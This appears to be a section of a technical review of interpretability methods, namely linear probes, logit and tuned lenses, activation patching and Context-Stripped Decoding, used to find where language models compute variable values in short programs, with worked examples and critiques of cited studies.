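Whether a linear probe can recover a number depends on how the hidden state encodes it. Simple encodings include a separate direction for each digit, a single direction along which larger numbers lie further out, and a circle on which numbers a fixed period apart share the same point.

| Encoding | Linear classifier | Linear estimate of the size |
|---|---|---|
| By digit | works | works |
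| By magnitude | works if there is little noise | works |
| Circle with period 10 | works | poor, because 9 lies next to 0 |
| Circle with period 5 | right at most half the time | poor, because 2 and 7 coincide |

Suppose the hidden state encodes only the magnitude `x`. A linear classifier can give each digit `k` the score `k*x - k*k/2`, which is highest for the digit closest to `x`. At `x = 5.2`, digit 5 scores 13.5 and digit 6 scores 13.2. The scores are close, so a little noise will make the probe confuse neighbouring digits. If the hidden state instead has a separate direction for each digit, we would not particularly expect the probe to confuse neighbours, so the pattern of errors is a clue to the encoding.

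If a model represents digits on a circle with period 10, a classifier can pick the digit whose angle is closest, but the best linear estimate of the digit's value explains only 63 percent of the variance. The last row of the table assumes that all ten digits are equally common. A model could also combine a period of 5 with a separate code for odd and even, which together identify every digit, so a probe that scores 50 percent may have found only the period-5 part.

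Kudo and colleagues cite work that found that language models encode the size of numbers linearly and that researchers could change individual digits independently. These findings support both an encoding by magnitude and one by digit, which can coexist.

Linear probes can also miss information that a model uses. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a two-layer transformer to do division in an arithmetic where numbers wrap around after 96. They replaced its usual linear output step with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20 percent. The linear probe succeeded in exactly those training runs where the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle.

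Saurez and colleagues argue that linear probes usually work because transformers apply linear maps to hidden states, both in attention and when they produce the output. This argument applies more strongly to the final answer than to intermediate values. In the four-line program, a standard model that answers correctly must make the final answer, 4, linearly readable at its last layer. The model might use the intermediate value, 5, only in MLPs, which can read nonlinear encodings. A failed linear probe is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't encode the 5 than that it doesn't encode the 4.

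A small nonlinear probe could find such encodings, but it can also memorise more and do more of the calculation itself. Chen and colleagues chose linear probes because a more powerful probe could make the answer seem available at an earlier layer than it is. If a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one, as Jin and Rinard's did on robot programs, running a control task for each probe can show how much of the gain could come from memorisation.

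### Logit lens and tuned lens

Two other methods decode hidden states with the model's own output matrix, `W_U`. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and this matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, add a learned correction for each layer:

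```
LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U
TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + c)
```

The tuned lens has a square matrix `A` and a vector `c` for each layer. For a hidden state of 512 numbers, `A` and `c` together have 262,656 parameters per layer, compared with 5,130 for a probe that predicts one of ten digits. The lens is trained to match the probabilities the model produces after its last layer, so its training doesn't use true runtime values. If the model will answer 6 when the right answer is 4, the lens is trained to predict 6, while a probe is trained to predict 4.

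The logit lens needs no training, but it is less reliable. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the current input token, which would be the colon at the end of `#a:`. Belrose and colleagues also found that in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B it was strongly biased towards some tokens compared with the model's final output, and that the tuned lens largely removed this bias. Chen and colleagues found that even at the last layer, where the logit lens should by definition match the model's output, it did so on at least 90 percent of the programs they analysed in only 12 of 16 models.

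Both lenses decode a hidden state as a prediction of the next token, which limits where they can reveal a runtime value. After `b = a + 3` the next token is a newline, so a lens may show a newline even if the hidden state also contains the value 5. Lenses work best at the last token before the answer, or in models that carry intermediate results in a form close to their output, as Liang and Pan's model does. At that model's six internal steps, the logit lens gave the correct intermediate value an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71, while linear probes came close to 1. The lens figures are averages over all layers, so they understate the lens's result at its best layer.

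Both lenses also replace all the remaining layers with a simple calculation. Chen and colleagues' Context-Stripped Decoding instead removes the code from the prompt and then runs those layers.

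## Checking that the probe reads the value and does not calculate it

*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki et al., 2024) concluded that models solve one-step subproblems while reading and leave only longer calculations for the written steps. The later version of the paper, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo et al., 2026), used almost the same experiment but concluded that models work out their answers while writing. The probes' scores fell sharply between the versions, and the most likely reason is that many of the early scores came from probe leakage.

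### Two versions of one experiment

The table gives the best scores for Qwen2.5-7B over the problem text, before the model writes anything. The earlier figures are from the April 2025 revision.

| Value | April 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| `B` at Level 3, one step | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| `A` at Level 3, two steps | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| All one-step values | 99.1–100% | about 36–51% |
| All two-step values | 46.0–54.7% | about 17–23% |

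The only three-step value, `A` at Level 5, scored 25.1 percent in April 2025.

In the earlier version, no whole problem occurred twice, but the same equation could occur in both the training and test sets. Only 110 equations that add or subtract two digits have a single-digit result, so 10,000 training problems would contain each of them about 90 times. A linear probe can memorise 110 answers if the hidden state has a different direction for each equation, which is easily possible in a vector of thousands of numbers. The probes may even have memorised some two-step answers, because Level 3 allows only 1,210 combinations of digits and signs, and each would occur about eight times in training, with different variable names.

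The later version keeps the equations in the two sets separate. Llama3.2-3B also solved fewer of the Level 3 problems in that version, 93.15 percent compared with 97.6 percent in the earlier one. The split of the probe data doesn't affect the model's answers, so the test problems or the prompts must also have differed. Training probes on the same hidden states with both splits would isolate the effect of the split.

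The later scores could also be too low. Each digit is the answer to only 11 of the 110 equations, and the probe trains on only some of those. It may learn features of those particular equations instead of the direction in which the model encodes the result, and then fail on new equations even if the model has computed their results.

One result in the earlier version suggests that overlapping equations don't always produce high scores. Kudo and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch, one only on Level 4 problems, where the third equation is irrelevant, and the other on random combinations of equations. They then probed both on Level 4. The best probe for the third equation's value scored 21.5 percent on the first model, which could learn to ignore that equation, and 98.2 percent on the second. The low score suggests that probes can't always calculate the value themselves,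 but it doesn't rule out leakage in the second model. A model that ignores an equation may never bring its two digits together in one hidden state, which would leave the probe with nothing to calculate from.

Patching doesn't rule out that the probe calculates the value, either. Kudo and colleagues could change Qwen2.5-7B's final answer by swapping the hidden states from which probes recovered `B`, but the swap would have the same effect if those states held only the digits and the sign.

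Overlap between training and test sets can also lower a probe's score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of paired questions that are almost identical but have opposite labels. When a random split put one question of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe at layer 8 was right 24 percent of the time, below chance. Keeping the pairs together raised its accuracy to 56 percent. Pairs of programs that differ in one digit could cause the same problem.

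### Is 17.8 percent the score for guessing?

In the later version, the best probe for `A` scored 17.8 percent on five models. A probe that always guessed the same digit would get this score if that digit were the answer to 17.8 percent of the test problems.

Whether guessing could explain the 17.8 percent depends on how the generator picks its numbers, which Kudo and colleagues don't specify. If every valid problem is equally likely, `A` takes each of the ten values 10 percent of the time. If the generator instead fills in one number at a time, choosing each from those that keep the result between 0 and 9, the most common values of `A` are 0 and 9, at 17.3 percent each. In a sample of 2,000 problems, either could easily reach 17.8 percent by chance. Holding out some equations for the test set can also make its answers uneven. Guessing is a plausible explanation, but only a count of the answers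 in the test set could confirm it.

When Kudo and colleagues used shorter output formats, the best scores before the answer rose to about 69 percent for one-step values and 35 to 41 percent for two-step values. This fits with the model delaying calculations when it has room to write them out.

### How a linear probe can add

A short derivation, not taken from any of these studies, shows how a linear probe can add even when no equation appears in both sets.

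Suppose the hidden state encodes the sizes of two operands, `a` and `b`, along two directions, as language models appear to do with numbers. The probe needs a score for every possible answer `s`, and each score must be a weighted sum of `a` and `b` plus a constant. These scores meet that condition:

```
score(s) = 2s(a + b) - s²
         = (a + b)² - (s - (a + b))²
```

The first line is linear in `a` and `b`, because `s` is a fixed number for each row of the probe's weights. In the second line, `(a + b)²` is the same for every candidate, and the term after it is zero only when `s` equals `a + b`. The correct sum therefore always gets the highest score. For `2 + 3`, the scores around the maximum are:

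| Candidate `s` | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 − 9 | 21 |
| 4 | 40 − 16 | 24 |
| 5 | 50 − 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 60 − 36 | 24 |
| 7 | 70 − 49 | 21 |

The probe outputs 5 for `2 + 3`, although no part of the model has added the two numbers. It can learn the weights for adding `a` and `b` from other sums, such as `1 + 2` and `4 + 3`, and then apply them to `2 + 3` without having seen it. It makes a mistake only if noise shifts its estimate of `a + b` by more than half a unit.

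Kudo and colleagues' equations mix addition and subtraction, which makes it harder for a linear probe to calculate the results itself. For example, changing the last digit from 1 to 3 raises the result of `5 + 1` from 6 to 8 but lowers the result of `9 - 1` from 8 to 6. If the hidden state encodes the digits and the sign separately, that change shifts the probe's scores in the same way in both cases, so it can't get all four results right.

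A probe that always adds would still get 65 of the 110 valid equations right, or 59 percent. It would be right on all 55 additions and on the 10 of the 55 subtractions that subtract 0. The one-step scores in the later version are lower, at 36 to 51 percent, so they could come entirely from probes that add. However, we don't know whether any single hidden state encodes both digits clearly enough for a probe to do this.

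The earlier scores of over 99 percent can't come from this trick if the model represents the sign and the digits separately. But a model may combine `- 3` into a single representation of "minus 3" in an early layer, since the two tokens are adjacent. A probe could then handle both operations with one addition.

### Testing the probe on the operands alone

To measure what the probe can calculate by itself, a researcher can train the same kind of probe on only the operands. Its input is the joined embeddings of the two digits, which are the vectors the model looks up before its first layer. If the embeddings of the ten digits are linearly independent, a linear probe can map each one to its digit's value and add the two, so it should be able to score perfectly on pure additions. A perfect score on this control would mean that a high score on the hidden states is no evidence that the model added.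 To get such evidence, a researcher has to compare layers or choose a different calculation.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) compares layers to check whether its probes calculate the value. Small nonlinear probes trained to recover the first digit of a correct sum often succeeded even when the model gave a wrong answer. This could mean that the model had the right answer and failed to output it, or that the probes were doing the addition. The operands were almost perfectly readable at layer 5, but the probes recovered the result accurately only in deeper layers. A probe that could add should have succeeded as soon as both operands were readable. The paper therefore favours a third explanation, that the deeper layers contain partial, noisy information about the result and the probe refines it.

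*The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports a similar delay in a model with 36 layers. Linear probes recovered almost no information about the result digit before layer 24 but scored over 80 percent from about that layer on. The logit lens recovered little until layer 30, so linear probes could apparently read the result several layers before it took the form of an output token.

Such delays make leakage less likely, but they don't rule it out. The operands may have to reach the same position before a probe can combine them, and later layers may encode their sizes more cleanly. The delay is most informative if the same kind of probe can already read both operands at the position and layer where it can't yet read the result.

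Another approach is conditional probing, which trains one probe on simple features of the input and another on those features plus the hidden states, then reports the difference. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) applies it to agents that call software tools in sequence. A linear probe on the model's hidden states predicted which calls depended on which with a score of 0.869, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five features describing only the positions of the calls reached 0.792, because many tasks followed the same order of calls. For a variable's value, the simple features would be the digits and signs in the equation and their positions.

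Another check is to compare the probe with the model's own output. Ravulapalli and Chadha had six models track a variable through Python programs and examined the trials the models got wrong. A probe recovered the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing would, but it never did better than the model's own output scores, which often ranked the right value second. A probe that calculated values reliably should have outperformed the model at least sometimes.

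### Comparing with an untrained network

The layers of an untrained network still mix information from different tokens. In the tool-call study, a probe on the hidden states of a randomly initialised model scored 0.755, not far below the score for the position features.

Such mixing can even be useful for calculation. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes experiments that train only a transformer's input and output embeddings and leave its internal layers at their random starting values. If such a model learns a task, its random layers could already do the necessary calculation, given a suitable encoding of the inputs. A probe on an untrained network can use the same random calculations, although training the probe doesn't change how the inputs are encoded.

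A probe doesn't necessarily score higher on a trained network than on an untrained one. In *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025), recurrent networks learned to predict the next state of a simulated world, with a linear probe's loss included in the training objective. Features that weren't part of the objective became easier to decode than in an untrained network only when the probe's loss had the highest weight tested.

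A probe may score higher on the trained model than on the untrained one even if the trained model doesn't calculate the value. Training can give the operands clearer representations or bring them together at one position, and either change would help a probe that calculates the value itself. The comparison therefore measures how much of the score depends on training, but not what the model learned.

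### Choosing results that a linear probe can't calculate

A linear probe can't calculate a result by adding up weighted operand values if the result isn't a linear function of the operands. Liang and Pan's linear probes, for example, recovered `x1 * x2 + 1` modulo 50 almost perfectly, where guessing would be right 2 percent of the time. A linear probe can't do this from separately encoded operands, so the network must have combined them. The probe could still have memorised pairs of operands, so such an experiment also has to test it on pairs that weren't in its training data. Liang and Pan used only runs in which the model answered correctly, so we learn little about what it represents when it fails.

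A complicated formula doesn't stop the probe from calculating the value if only one operand varies. An example is `b = a * 7 % 10`, where `%` gives the remainder. If the hidden state has a separate direction for each value of `a`, a linear probe can learn to map 3 to 1, 4 to 8 and so on. To prevent this, both operands have to vary, and the effect of changing one has to depend on the other, as it does when addition and subtraction are mixed.

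Carries in column addition are a poor target for the opposite reason. A column produces a carry when its two digits and any incoming carry add up to at least 10, so a linear probe can calculate the carry by adding the three numbers and comparing the total with a threshold. The result digit is harder to calculate because it drops back to 0 when the total reaches 10. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), linear probes could decode carries at the end of the prompt but gave no evidence of reliably recovering the result digit on new problems. We would also expect this pattern if the hidden states contained the digits and the probes calculated the carries. According to the paper, the carry results don't establish that the model uses the decoded direction.

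### Giving the commands other meanings

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, approach leakage by asking how well a probe can learn a different interpretation of the same text. They again trained a model on robot programs without showing it the intermediate states. They then trained two probes on the same hidden states. One predicted the robot's true intermediate states. The other predicted the states that would have resulted if the commands for moving, turning left and turning right had exchanged meanings. A probe that works everything out from the names of the commands should learn both versions equally well, so the difference in accuracy measures what the model contributed:

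```
difference = accuracy(true meanings) - accuracy(exchanged meanings)
```

The comparison is fair only if the exchanged meanings are no harder to learn than the original ones. Jin and Rinard require this both when the language model was trained on the same meanings as the probe and when it was trained on the other ones. Exchanging the meanings of the three movement commands satisfies both conditions because it only changes the names in the language, so they don't need to train a second language model.

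Jin and Rinard's earlier relabelling test didn't guarantee this. One of its alternative languages turned two commands that leave the robot in place into turning commands, which made its states harder to predict and may have caused some of the fall in the probes' scores. The earlier test also used programs that the model wrote after seeing the intended final grid, so the programs contained information about the true meanings. For the new test, they chose programs at random and replaced the final grid with another copy of the initial one.

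At the end of training, their nonlinear probes gave these approximate results:

| States probed | Hidden layers in probe | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6–10 commands | 1 | 48% | 12 points |
| After 6–10 commands | 2 | 51% | 15 points |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 commands | 1 | 52% | 4 points |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 commands | 2 | 58% | 7 points |

The model was trained on final grids only for programs with 6 to 10 commands. Probes were more accurate on other lengths, but the model contributed less there, so accuracy alone would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order. All the differences were positive, including those for linear probes, so the model encoded something about the true states.

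The result depends on the choice of alternative meanings. When Jin and Rinard swapped only the meanings of left and right, the differences fluctuated around zero. This swap usually mirrors the robot's path, so the two sets of labels are very similar. They therefore don't treat a zero difference from one alternative as evidence that the model has learned nothing.

For equations, a researcher could create alternative labels by exchanging plus and minus, keeping only equations with a single-digit result either way. `5 + 3` would then have the true label 8 and the alternative label 2. If the hidden state represents the sizes of the two operands separately, a linear probe can calculate `a - b` as easily as `a + b`, so better accuracy on the true labels would suggest that the model had done some of the calculation. But swapping the operands changes a difference but not a sum, so if the hidden state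 had lost their order, the probe would be more accurate on the true labels for additions even if the model had calculated nothing.

### When the value is there but the output doesn't read it

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, combined several of these controls with tests of what the model uses. They trained three 10-layer transformers to find a digit of a number `N` written in another base `B`. `D` gives the position of the digit, counting from 0 on the right. The answer is:

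```
floor(N / B^D) mod B
```

For `N = 100`, `B = 7` and `D = 2`, the formula gives 7² = 49, then 100 / 49 = 2.04, which rounds down to 2. The answer is the remainder when this is divided by 7, which is also 2. Going by the formula, a model might calculate the power first, then the quotient and finally the remainder. The transformers answered 99.83 percent of the test questions correctly, on combinations of number and base that they hadn't seen in training.

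Darade and Thorat trained linear probes for the quantities in the formula. They measured R², the share of the variation that a probe explains, where 1 is perfect. They also tried to predict the same quantities directly from `N`, `B` and `D`, and repeated the probing on untrained copies of the networks. The last column shows how much training closed the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score, at the layer where training helped most.

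| Quantity | Best position and layer | Probe R² | R² from `N`, `B`, `D` | Gap closed by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `B^D` | token for `D`, first layer | 1.00 | 0.25 | 98% |
| `floor(N / B^D)` | token for `D`, third layer | 0.96 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Answer | output, last layer | 0.94 | 0.33 | 89% |

Predicting the quotient directly from three plain numbers was too weak a control. It gave an R² of 0.50, compared with 0.96 from the hidden states, which makes the network's contribution look large. But the untrained networks also encoded the quotient well, in some cases nearly as well as the trained ones. This is probably because hidden states contain a separate vector for each digit of `N` and random nonlinear combinations of these vectors, all of which a linear probe can use.

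The quotient depends on `N`, `B` and `D`, so if the output read it from the token for `D`, a change in any of the three should affect the answer. Darade and Thorat replaced the vectors that the output positions read from that token with the corresponding vectors from another question. The answer never changed when the other question had a different `N` or `B`, but when it had a different `D`, the answer changed to the other question's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The output was therefore reading the digit position from this token, not the quotient that the probes had found there.

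Blocking attention from the output to the same token gave a consistent result. Accuracy was 99.75 percent with the block in the last six layers, but fell to 73 percent with it in just the first two. Darade and Thorat also searched for the most important attention links. When they kept about a fifth of the possible links, the model still got 93.4 percent of the answers right. Information about `N`, `B` and `D` moved through those links mostly separately and came together only at the output.

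Darade and Thorat don't conclude that the model never follows the formula. They didn't analyse how the output positions arrive at the answer, and those positions might still calculate the quotient from the three inputs.

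## Testing whether the model uses the value it encodes

Darade and Thorat used probes to find a quotient encoded in the transformers they trained, but only an intervention showed that the output did not depend on it.

One way to intervene is to delete the value. Barez and colleagues point out that this works only if a probe can decode the value and the researcher can erase it without erasing anything else. The effect of deletion also needs to be compared with the effect of removing random directions. When Sharma and colleagues removed the two, four or eight directions that their probe relied on, their bracket-closing transformers behaved as before, but removing equally many random directions caused large drops in accuracy. Activation patching instead replaces the value with another plausible one.

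### Patching a two-line program

```
a = 2
b = 3 + a
#b:
```

The answer is 5. Changing the first constant to 4 gives a program with the same number of tokens and the answer 7. An experiment on this pair takes three forward passes, following the scheme in *PatchLens* (2026):

1. Run the source program, with `a = 4`, and save the hidden state at one position and layer.
2. Run the destination program, with `a = 2`, and record the model's scores for 5 and 7.
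3. Run the destination program again, put the saved state in place of the model's own at the same position and layer, and let the remaining layers continue.

If the answer becomes 7, the copied state was enough to change it. How informative this is depends on where the swap is made. The two runs have identical hidden states before the changed constant, so a swap there does nothing. Swapping at the constant itself in the first layers amounts to editing the program, and swapping at the final colon after the last layer amounts to copying the answer. A swap at the `a` at the end of line 2 is more informative because that is the first position where everything needed to compute `b` is available to the model.

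Even there, an answer of 7 is ambiguous. The copied state might contain the sum, or it might contain only the new value of `a`, to which later layers add the 3. A second source program that changes both constants, `a = 4` and `b = 2 + a`, separates these cases:

| What the copied state supplies | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| The sum, 6 | 6 |
| Only the value of `a`, 4 | 7 |
| Nothing the model uses | 5 |

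As with Kudo and colleagues' patches, the model could still answer 6 from a state that carries the 4 and the 2 separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports a similar ambiguity. Copying a state from "add 10, then double" into "add 100, then double" mainly made the source problem's final answer more likely, perhaps only because the copied state already contained it.

A stricter test checks whether everything after the patch follows the source program. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) applies it to ten small transformers that run the same layers repeatedly while tracking a state through 32 actions. The experiment swapped one hidden state at the eighth action and used a simulator to compute what should follow. In every model, all 237 test pairs matched the simulator at each of the remaining 24 positions. The experiment read each answer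 at the repetition where it was due, because the models did not keep their answers until the end. The match shows that the swapped hidden state is enough to drive the rest of the computation, but not that the model could encode the tracked state only in that form.

### Measuring the change

Counting only changed answers misses smaller effects, so researchers often measure how far a patch moves the scores from one answer towards the other:

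```
margin   = score(7) - score(5)
recovery = (patched margin - destination margin)
           / (source margin - destination margin)
```

Suppose the margin is −4 in the destination run and 6 in the source run. A patch that raises it to −1 has a recovery of 0.3, but the model still answers 5. A patch that raises it to 1 has a recovery of 0.5 and changes the answer to 7. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer such score differences, but they warn that the margin also rises when a patch merely damages the model and lowers the score for 5, so researchers should check both scores separately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and different ways of changing the prompt can lead to different conclusions.

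Heimersheim and Nanda also separate states sufficient to produce an answer from states necessary to maintain it. In the two-line program, an answer of 7 means the copied state was sufficient. If the model answers neither 5 nor 7, the original state was necessary for 5, but the new one was not sufficient for 7. If it still answers 5, the state may be irrelevant, or the model may have another copy of `b` elsewhere. Some models also compensate for disabled components. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

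Swapping a hidden state without changing the model's answer can still be informative if a probe had found something at that position. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that when models write rhyming couplets, their hidden states contain information about the coming rhyme. Swapping the state at the line break redirected the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B. The same swap had no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but swapping the state at the last word before the break affected the rhyme in both.

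### Controls and false successes

Inserting any new vector into a model can change its output, so a patching experiment needs controls. For the two-line program, one control inserts the state from a program with other names in which `b` is also 5. This should leave the answer unchanged. Other controls insert a state from an unrelated program or a random vector of the same length. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses a correct state from another prompt and an arbitrary different state as controls, along with unpatched reruns to measure how often the answer changes by itself.

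*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) illustrates why random vectors are a useful comparison. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying hidden states from written reasoning into a prompt for a direct answer often produced the right answer. When random vectors of the same length replaced the states that had worked, 20.7 percent of the replacements still produced the right answer.

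A patch can also produce the expected answer by a route that the model never uses on ordinary input. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such routes in four models and kept them inactive on ordinary prompts. They used a method that learns which direction of the hidden state to swap. On a pronoun task, when the planted routes were easy to detect, 81 to 100 percent of the successful learned swaps relied mainly on them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successes showed signs of an unnatural route, but in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did on a grammar task when Liu and Chen barred the swaps from the most obvious directions. Their detector often misses routes in which every unit stays within its normal range, so the true rates could be higher.

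Copying a complete hidden state from another input is safer in one respect, because the model did produce that state. Mixing parts of two states can create one that the model might never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves for a simple geometric model that swapping single coordinates between natural states will eventually create unnatural ones.

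Exact patching requires a separate forward pass for each combination of position and layer. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects with less compute, but Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that its estimates can be unreliable where later layers respond nonlinearly. They treat exact patching as the reference.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, applied exact patching to short Python functions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including CodeLlama-7B-Python and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote 45 sets of functions whose versions differ in one or two places, such as "odd" for "even" in a comment, or 1 for 0 in a comparison. They then patched between versions and measured how far the predicted output moved:

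| Position | Layer of best recovery (median) | Best recovery (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tokens | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Intermediate tokens | about 10–11 | 0.52 |
| Last token | about 23–26 | 1.00 |

We expect values near 1 in the first and last rows, for the same reasons as at the constant and the final colon in the two-line program. The intermediate tokens are more informative about how the models work. Few tokens carried the difference through the middle layers. The median was one per run, counting only tokens with a recovery of at least 0.3. Abdelsalam and colleagues traced differences between comments and code, so the result doesn't show where a model keeps the value of a particular variable.

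### Decoding a state without the code

Chen and colleagues combine patching with probes to find out when a hidden state becomes usable. They say a state has Availability if a linear probe recovers the correct answer from it, and Readiness if the model's remaining layers can decode that answer with the code removed. They test Readiness with Context-Stripped Decoding (CSD).

CSD builds on *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method for moving a hidden state into a different prompt. For example, a researcher can put the state for the name of a country in place of X in "The capital of X is". After the move, the model can get no more information from the original prompt. As Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, the remaining layers can still add information, so a correct output doesn't guarantee that all the information in it came from the state.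 In a program, the remaining layers might compute a sum from two operands that the state encodes separately, so readiness doesn't prove that the model had already computed the value before the move.

Chen and colleagues run the full prompt, which ends with a question such as `# The value of result is "`, and save the last token's hidden state after layer `l`. They then run the question alone, replace its last token's state after the same layer, and let the remaining layers continue. Because the question by itself makes some digits more likely than others, they subtract the scores it produces without a patch:

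```
CSD(l) = softmax( z_patch(l) - z_base )
```

Here `z_patch(l)` contains the scores after the patch and `z_base` the scores for the question alone. The softmax covers the ten digits and an eleventh class for all other tokens. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the question strongly favoured 1, and the most likely digit was typically about 15 times as probable as the least likely one. That ratio corresponds to a difference of 2.7 in the scores, as in this invented example:

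| Digit | After the patch | Question alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The subtraction changes CSD's choice from 1 to 5. Independent work supports some correction of this kind. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often described broccoli as green even when the copied state came from a prompt about purple broccoli. Contrasting the scores with those from an unpatched prompt improved performance by up to a relative 33 percent.

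### Two landmark layers

Chen and colleagues record the first layer where the probe is right, which marks Availability, and the first layer where the probe and CSD are both right, which marks Readiness.

They call the interval between the two landmarks Brewing. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, it spans 10.7 layers on average, about 38 percent of the network. Across the 16 models, the average ranges from 24 to 42 percent. These averages include only programs that reach both landmarks. Under the stricter rule of three correct layers in a row, the average stayed at around 10 layers, but a quarter of the programs that had reached the joint landmark no longer did.

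The joint landmark's definition requires the probe to be right, so it can't come before the first landmark, and their order isn't evidence that Availability precedes Readiness. The probe was right no later than CSD in 74.2 percent of samples, which is better evidence. In the remaining samples, the model's own layers could decode the answer before the probe could, only one of the methods ever succeeded, or neither did.

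Chen and colleagues interpret the interval as time in which the model turns an available answer into a usable one. Probe leakage could explain part of it on the arithmetic programs, where the probe may be adding up the operands while the model is still computing the sum. This kind of leakage can't explain the interval on the Value Tracking programs, which pass a value along without any arithmetic. Their interval is the longest, at 43 percent of the depth averaged over the 16 models, compared with 30 percent for arithmetic. But the probe learns from labelled examples how each layer encodes the answer, while CSD gets no training, so some of the interval may be due to the probe's training.

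### Four outcomes

Programs fall into four groups based on the landmarks and the final answer. The table shows an invented example of each group for a 28-layer model and a program whose answer is 5.

| Outcome | Probe first right | Probe and CSD both right | CSD in the last quarter of layers | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | layer 5 | layer 14 | mostly 5 | 5 |
| Overprocessed | layer 5 | layer 14 | moves from 5 to 6 | 6 |
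| Misresolved | layer 5 | never | 7, with average probability 0.6 | 7 |
| Unresolved | layer 5 | never | no digit above 0.3 | 8 |

A program is Resolved if it reaches the joint landmark and the model answers correctly, and Overprocessed if it reaches the landmark but the model then answers incorrectly. A program that never reaches the landmark is Misresolved if CSD's probability for one digit, averaged over the last quarter of the layers, is at least 0.5, and Unresolved otherwise. Moving this threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 shifts at most 6.9 percent of programs between these two groups. Chen and colleagues label programs on which the probe is never right No Brewing and report them separately.

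This classification lets them tell apart failures that look the same in the output, for example when they add arithmetic steps or unroll a loop. The classification requires the true answer, but they also built a score that doesn't, although training the probes still required true answers. The score is high when CSD's predictions are confident in the last quarter of the layers and match the probe's. It separated Resolved programs from the rest with an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

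### Three interventions

Chen and colleagues tested whether hidden states at these landmarks affect Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's output as the landmarks' definitions suggest. They first moved states from layers around the joint landmark into the neutral prompt `# The value of x is "`. The model could continue with any token, and they subtracted no baseline. Averaged over the six program families, the share of correct answers rose from 9.3 percent for states from two to eight layers before the landmark to 30.5 percent for states at the landmark. For Value Tracking, it reached 50.9 percent for states from two to four layers after the landmark.

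This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the neutral prompt differs from the CSD prompt only in the variable's name, and the joint landmark is by definition a layer where CSD succeeds. We would therefore expect some rise even if the layer had no special importance. The transfer also fails for most programs at the landmark, so a state that counts as ready is often unusable under slightly different conditions.

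In the second intervention, Chen and colleagues restored the state from the joint landmark two layers later in Overprocessed programs. Replacing the later state completely corrected only 10.4 percent of answers on average, and rescaling the copied state to the length of the later one corrected 31.5 percent. A blend worked best:

```
new state = 0.7 * later state + 0.3 * landmark state
```

Inserting the landmark state two layers later corrected 47.8 percent on average. When it was inserted six layers later, the average over the families fell to about 26 percent.

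The third intervention concerned Unresolved programs. Chen and colleagues took the state from the first layer where the probe was right and blended it in near the end of the network, in the same proportions. At the earliest of the three layers they tried, this corrected 22 to 38 percent of answers, depending on the family. For both interventions, they applied the same blend to Resolved programs to see whether it would spoil correct answers:

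| Family | Overprocessed, corrected | Resolved, still right | Unresolved, corrected | Resolved, still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Tracking | 67.3% | 96.0% | 34% | 100% |
| Computing | 39.6% | 60.0% | 22% | 100% |
| Conditional | 52.2% | 92.0% | 38% | 100% |
| Function Call | 36.7% | 70.8% | 22% | 100% |
| Loop | 45.8% | 68.0% | 30% | 84% |
| Loop-unrolled | 44.9% | 76.0% | 22% | 96% |

The second and third columns are for the landmark blend, and the last two are for the late blend. Each family contributed up to 50 failed programs and 25 Resolved programs.

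On arithmetic programs, the landmark blend corrected 39.6 percent of the wrong answers but made 40 percent of the right ones wrong, so its effect there is not limited to undoing errors. The late blend made far fewer correct answers wrong, possibly because early hidden states tend to have smaller norms than late ones, so adding 30 percent of an early state changes little.

The Resolved programs show how much damage a blend does, but not whether a different vector would have corrected as many errors. If the right digit is often the model's second choice, a random disturbance could sometimes make it the first. Blending in a random vector of the same length would test this. A stricter control would blend in the state from a layer where the probe and CSD agree on a wrong digit. If this produced the wrong digit just as often, the intervention would show that such states can steer the output, but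 not that the model had reached the right answer and then lost it.

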